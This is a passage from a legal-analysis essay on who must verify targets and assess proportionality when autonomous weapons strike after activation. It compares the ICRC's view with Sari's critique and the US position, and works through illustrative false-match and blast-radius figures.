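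Verification also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not complete verification, and Norway requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. By the same reasoning, attackers would have to identify a launcher again after it had been hidden behind trees for a minute.

| Part | Case A: operator picks | Case B: weapon searches | Case C: software recommends |
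|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator, before launch | People study the area, and the weapon later observes the vehicle | Software, and the officer if they ask for more |
| Assessing reliability | Operator, before launch | People set the match threshold, and the weapon applies it | Software gives a score, and the officer decides how far to trust it |
| Classifying in law | Operator, before launch | People, for launchers as a category | Officer, before approval |
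| Confirming the object | Operator, before launch | Weapon, after activation | Officer and crew, before launch |

In case A, the operator can complete all four parts before firing, but a separate duty continues during the flight. If attackers learn that the target is of the wrong kind, or that civilians would be harmed excessively, they must do what they feasibly can to cancel or delay the strike. If a bus stops beside the launcher and the operator sees it in time, the operator may have to break off the attack.

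Jamming can make this impossible, and the law does not require what is not feasible. But the attacker chose the weapon, and the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. The argument seems equally sound for a missile with only execution autonomy. If a crew could just as easily have used a missile with a working link, the rules on precautions may have required them to choose it.

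In case C, the officer may use the software's information but still has to assess its reliability. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another, so two flags based on the same report would count for little. The US military manual's list of feasible precautions also begins with reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information. Twenty seconds may be all that is feasible when a missile is approaching, but it is hard to call that "everything feasible" when the target is a parked launcher and the officer could have ordered another drone pass.

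Lawyers disagree about Case B. Before activation, people can establish that launchers are lawful targets, but they have no particular vehicle to confirm yet. The weapon does that later, and the Harpy does it more directly than a weapon with learned recognition, such as the SPICE-250 in a search role.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but legal determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Because nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, people must make those determinations before activating it. The ICRC therefore treats each attack by such a weapon as beginning at activation, even if the strike comes hours later. It compares these weapons to mines, because under the treaty rules on mines, several duties that normally concern attacks apply when someone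 lays the mine.

On this view, a commander who activates the weapon in case B has to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful. This duty covers anything that might trigger the weapon anywhere in the search area while it is active, allowing for changes that the commander could reasonably foresee. It would be an indiscriminate attack to send a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it, or to activate it without knowing what else might trigger it.

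Whether a commander can realistically vouch for every strike depends on the surroundings. Suppose a detector mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, and its mistakes are independent. If 10 civilian vehicles pass through the area, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. If 1,000 pass through, it is about 63%. A commander could perhaps vouch for every strike in the first case but not in the second. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, and wants these weapons kept away from civilians.

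The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature has a similar purpose, because the legal status of these objects is the least likely to change between activation and strike. People's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder a weapon, but attacking the surrendering soldier is illegal. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they could be used without a significant risk of breaking the law.

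### Sari's reply

Sari argues that the Red Cross is wrong to place the duty to verify a target at the moment of activation. Verification concerns the specific object the weapon will strike, and at activation nobody knows which object that will be, so commanders cannot complete the duty then, however carefully they prepare.

Sari also doubts that technical tasks can be separated from legal determinations. A weapon that observes a truck and compares it with a stored profile, to a level of confidence that people have set, is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both parts of a legal duty. If no machine may perform any legal part of verification, and only the machine can confirm the target in case B, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion. The ICRC does not, because it wants to ban some autonomous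 weapons and restrict the rest.

In a shorter article for the Lieber Institute, Sari finds a further tension within the Red Cross paper. The paper requires attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during an attack, as far as feasible, and says that instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves. But if the attack begins at activation, someone or something has to collect that information while the weapon is searching, and Sari concludes that it must be the machine.

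Sari argues instead that people always bear the duty but may use machines to carry it out. The article does not reserve verification for humans, and its French text refers to "ceux qui" ("those who") plan or decide, a phrase that is not limited to natural persons. One objection is that the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and machines do not doubt. Sari answers that a weapon can comply with this rule by holding fire when its confidence is below an adequate threshold.

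The law limits how much people can delegate to a machine. If people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets requires them to take part, other things being equal. A machine could do the whole job only if it met the required standard of certainty and the military benefit of using it outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

### Can a commander verify every strike in advance?

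The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would not outlaw all autonomous weapons, despite the charge that it would. Suppose a commander has examined a closed valley and found three enemy launchers and no other vehicles, and nothing else can enter before the weapon runs out of fuel. The commander can judge in advance that all three launchers are lawful targets, so a person has already made that judgment about whichever one the weapon attacks. The weapon only has to detect the launcher, which the ICRC could reasonably call a technical task.

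But that answer covers few cases. If a person has examined everything that the weapon could hit, the weapon is almost attacking a group of targets that people selected, and under many definitions it would no longer be autonomous. Ship defences are a better example of what the Red Cross has in mind. The crew has not seen the incoming missile beforehand, but it may know that nothing else nearby flies so low and so fast. That judgment about a category gives good grounds for every strike, but there is no equivalent judgment to make on a public road.

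Sari's point about collecting information during the attack is also weaker than it looks. The ICRC wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, as far as feasible, and that person can collect some of the information if the link to the weapon works. The tension remains for a weapon that flies without a link. The ICRC would require such a weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it when necessary. This mechanism can end the search, but it doesn't give anyone the information needed to judge whether the next object the weapon matches is a school bus.

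The second part of verification poses a difficulty for Sari. A weapon can check whether a truck scores above 0.90, but a score of 0.90 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the truck is a launcher. That chance depends on the traffic, as the invented district shows. Someone has to decide whether 0.90 is good enough in this place at this hour. Sari accepts that people set the threshold and that they should delegate a task only if they can anticipate how the machine will perform it. In practice, anticipating this requires much of the knowledge about the surroundings that the Red Cross demands at activation.

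Sari is probably right about when verification ends. A commander cannot verify an object that nobody has found, and treating activation as the start of the attack does not change that. The ICRC has the stronger argument about what the commander must know before letting a machine complete the attack. The two positions would differ in practice mainly over a weapon that had proved very accurate among civilian traffic. Sari's reading could allow its use there, but the ICRC's proposed limits would not.

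The Red Cross does not appear to have published a reply to Sari. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) restates its main concerns without mentioning Sari's argument, but acknowledges that some of the proposed rules would go beyond existing law. Part of Sari's criticism therefore doesn't apply to those rules, because governments could agree to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians even if present law allowed them there.

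Lawyers were divided before this exchange. Sari cites Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36, who argued in 2016 that programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives abandons human agency under the law. William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, reads Article 57 as leaving open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions it requires.

A treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon. At the November review conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The June version of the rolling text had called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Even that phrase could mean either that a person must make each assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it.

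### Proportionality after activation

Even when a vehicle is confirmed to be a launcher, the lawfulness of striking it depends on its surroundings and its military value at the time. It may be in an empty field or next to a block of flats. Destroying it may matter a great deal an hour before an enemy attack and very little after the enemy has run out of rockets. A commander who has activated the weapon in case B may not know where or when it will find a launcher.

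Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected a target. The ICRC instead requires the commander to ensure in advance that every possible strike would be proportionate. It allows some strikes to be considered together, but unrelated strikes need separate assessments. For example, if several weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air defence system, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the whole operation.

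Sari's view of the timing seems too strict. The proportionality rule concerns harm that an attacker may expect, and people can form expectations before they know every detail. A commander who sends a weapon with a large warhead into a crowded town can foresee excessive harm without knowing which street it will hit, so the rule seems relevant to that decision. The sounder approach is to assess the range of likely strikes before activation and the actual strike afterwards. Sari still expects commanders to plan for compliance, so the two views may differ little in practice.

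The order in which a weapon attacks its matches can also raise a legal problem. If an attacker can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires choosing the one expected to endanger civilians least. In the earlier example, two vehicles scored 0.97 and 0.93, and the weapon's rule was to attack the one with the highest score. If both are launchers of similar value, but the first is beside a school and the second is alone in a field, the attacker should choose the second, while a rule based only on scores would select the first.

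### Three ways to design for compliance

Someone or something has to make these assessments after activation, and Sari sets out three designs for doing so.

When the weapon finds a launcher, it can send the images to an operator, who judges the surroundings and approves or refuses the strike. This turns case B into something close to case C. Asking the operator takes time, and it requires a communications link, so it fails under the jamming that leads many armed forces to want autonomous weapons. Whether this makes it operationally self-defeating, as Sari calls it in the Lieber Institute article, depends on the target. A one-minute delay could be fatal to a ship under missile attack, but a launcher that needs ten minutes to reload may still be there after that minute.

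Another design delegates the assessment to the weapon, which keeps the speed and works without a link. However, Sari reports almost universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the value judgments that proportionality requires. Better software might recognise a school or estimate a blast radius very accurately, but it would still have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and engineers have no agreed set of right answers for testing that comparison. They could give the weapon fixed weights, but these would go wrong in situations nobody anticipated, as the points system did when it made a machine attack three launchers beside a house.

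The weapon can also be programmed to disengage whenever a strike might harm civilians or civilian objects, so that it never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sari considers this the least technically demanding option, but one that severely limits the weapon's usefulness. Civilian objects are the main difficulty, since even a parked car or a garden shed can require a proportionality assessment.

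An invented example shows how much it would restrict a weapon to attack launchers only when no civilian object is in range. Suppose its warhead can damage anything within 50 metres, an area of 0.00785 square kilometres, and civilian objects are scattered at random around the launchers. With 10 such objects per square kilometre, the chance that none is in range is e^(−0.0785), or about 92%, so the weapon could attack most of the launchers it finds. With 100 per square kilometre, the chance falls to about 46%, and with 500, to about 2%. An enemy who learned the rule could protect every launcher by parking it next to a civilian car.

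The weapon also has to detect what it should avoid, which is not easy technically. In the middle case, if it has a 10% chance of missing each civilian object, about 8% of the strikes it carries out will still have at least one civilian object in range. People inside a building may not be visible at all.

These designs can be combined. A weapon could strike a launcher in an empty field without approval, refer one near a house to a person, and hold fire if nobody responds. This is slower than full delegation but leaves the difficult judgments to people, provided the weapon can identify which cases are difficult.

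### The US view

The United States does not accept that the law prescribes a fixed level of human control. In a 2024 submission, it said the central issue is people's ability to rely on weapons to select and engage targets. Under its approach, commanders and operators who rely on weapons in this way remain responsible.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how the US delegation defended this view in Geneva. In March 2026 the delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that existing law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard would put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it. A system defending against drones, for instance, may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition in a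 city.

The example is convincing and fits the feasibility standard in Article 57. But keeping a person responsible does not determine what they must find out before an attack. A commander can sincerely trust a detector that is wrong two times in three, and holding the commander responsible afterwards does not prevent the mistaken attacks.

The Lieber Institute article raises a similar concern about Israel's reported use of Lavender. Officers kept the authority to approve strikes but reportedly had little time to examine them. The article recommends minimum review procedures, software that is easier to understand, and stricter control for riskier functions. None of these requires the same level of control for every weapon. A minimum procedure could require a force to record, for each type of attack, who or what performs each of the four parts of verification and how reliably. For the weapon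 in case B, that record would have to include how often its matches are wrong where the commander plans to use it.
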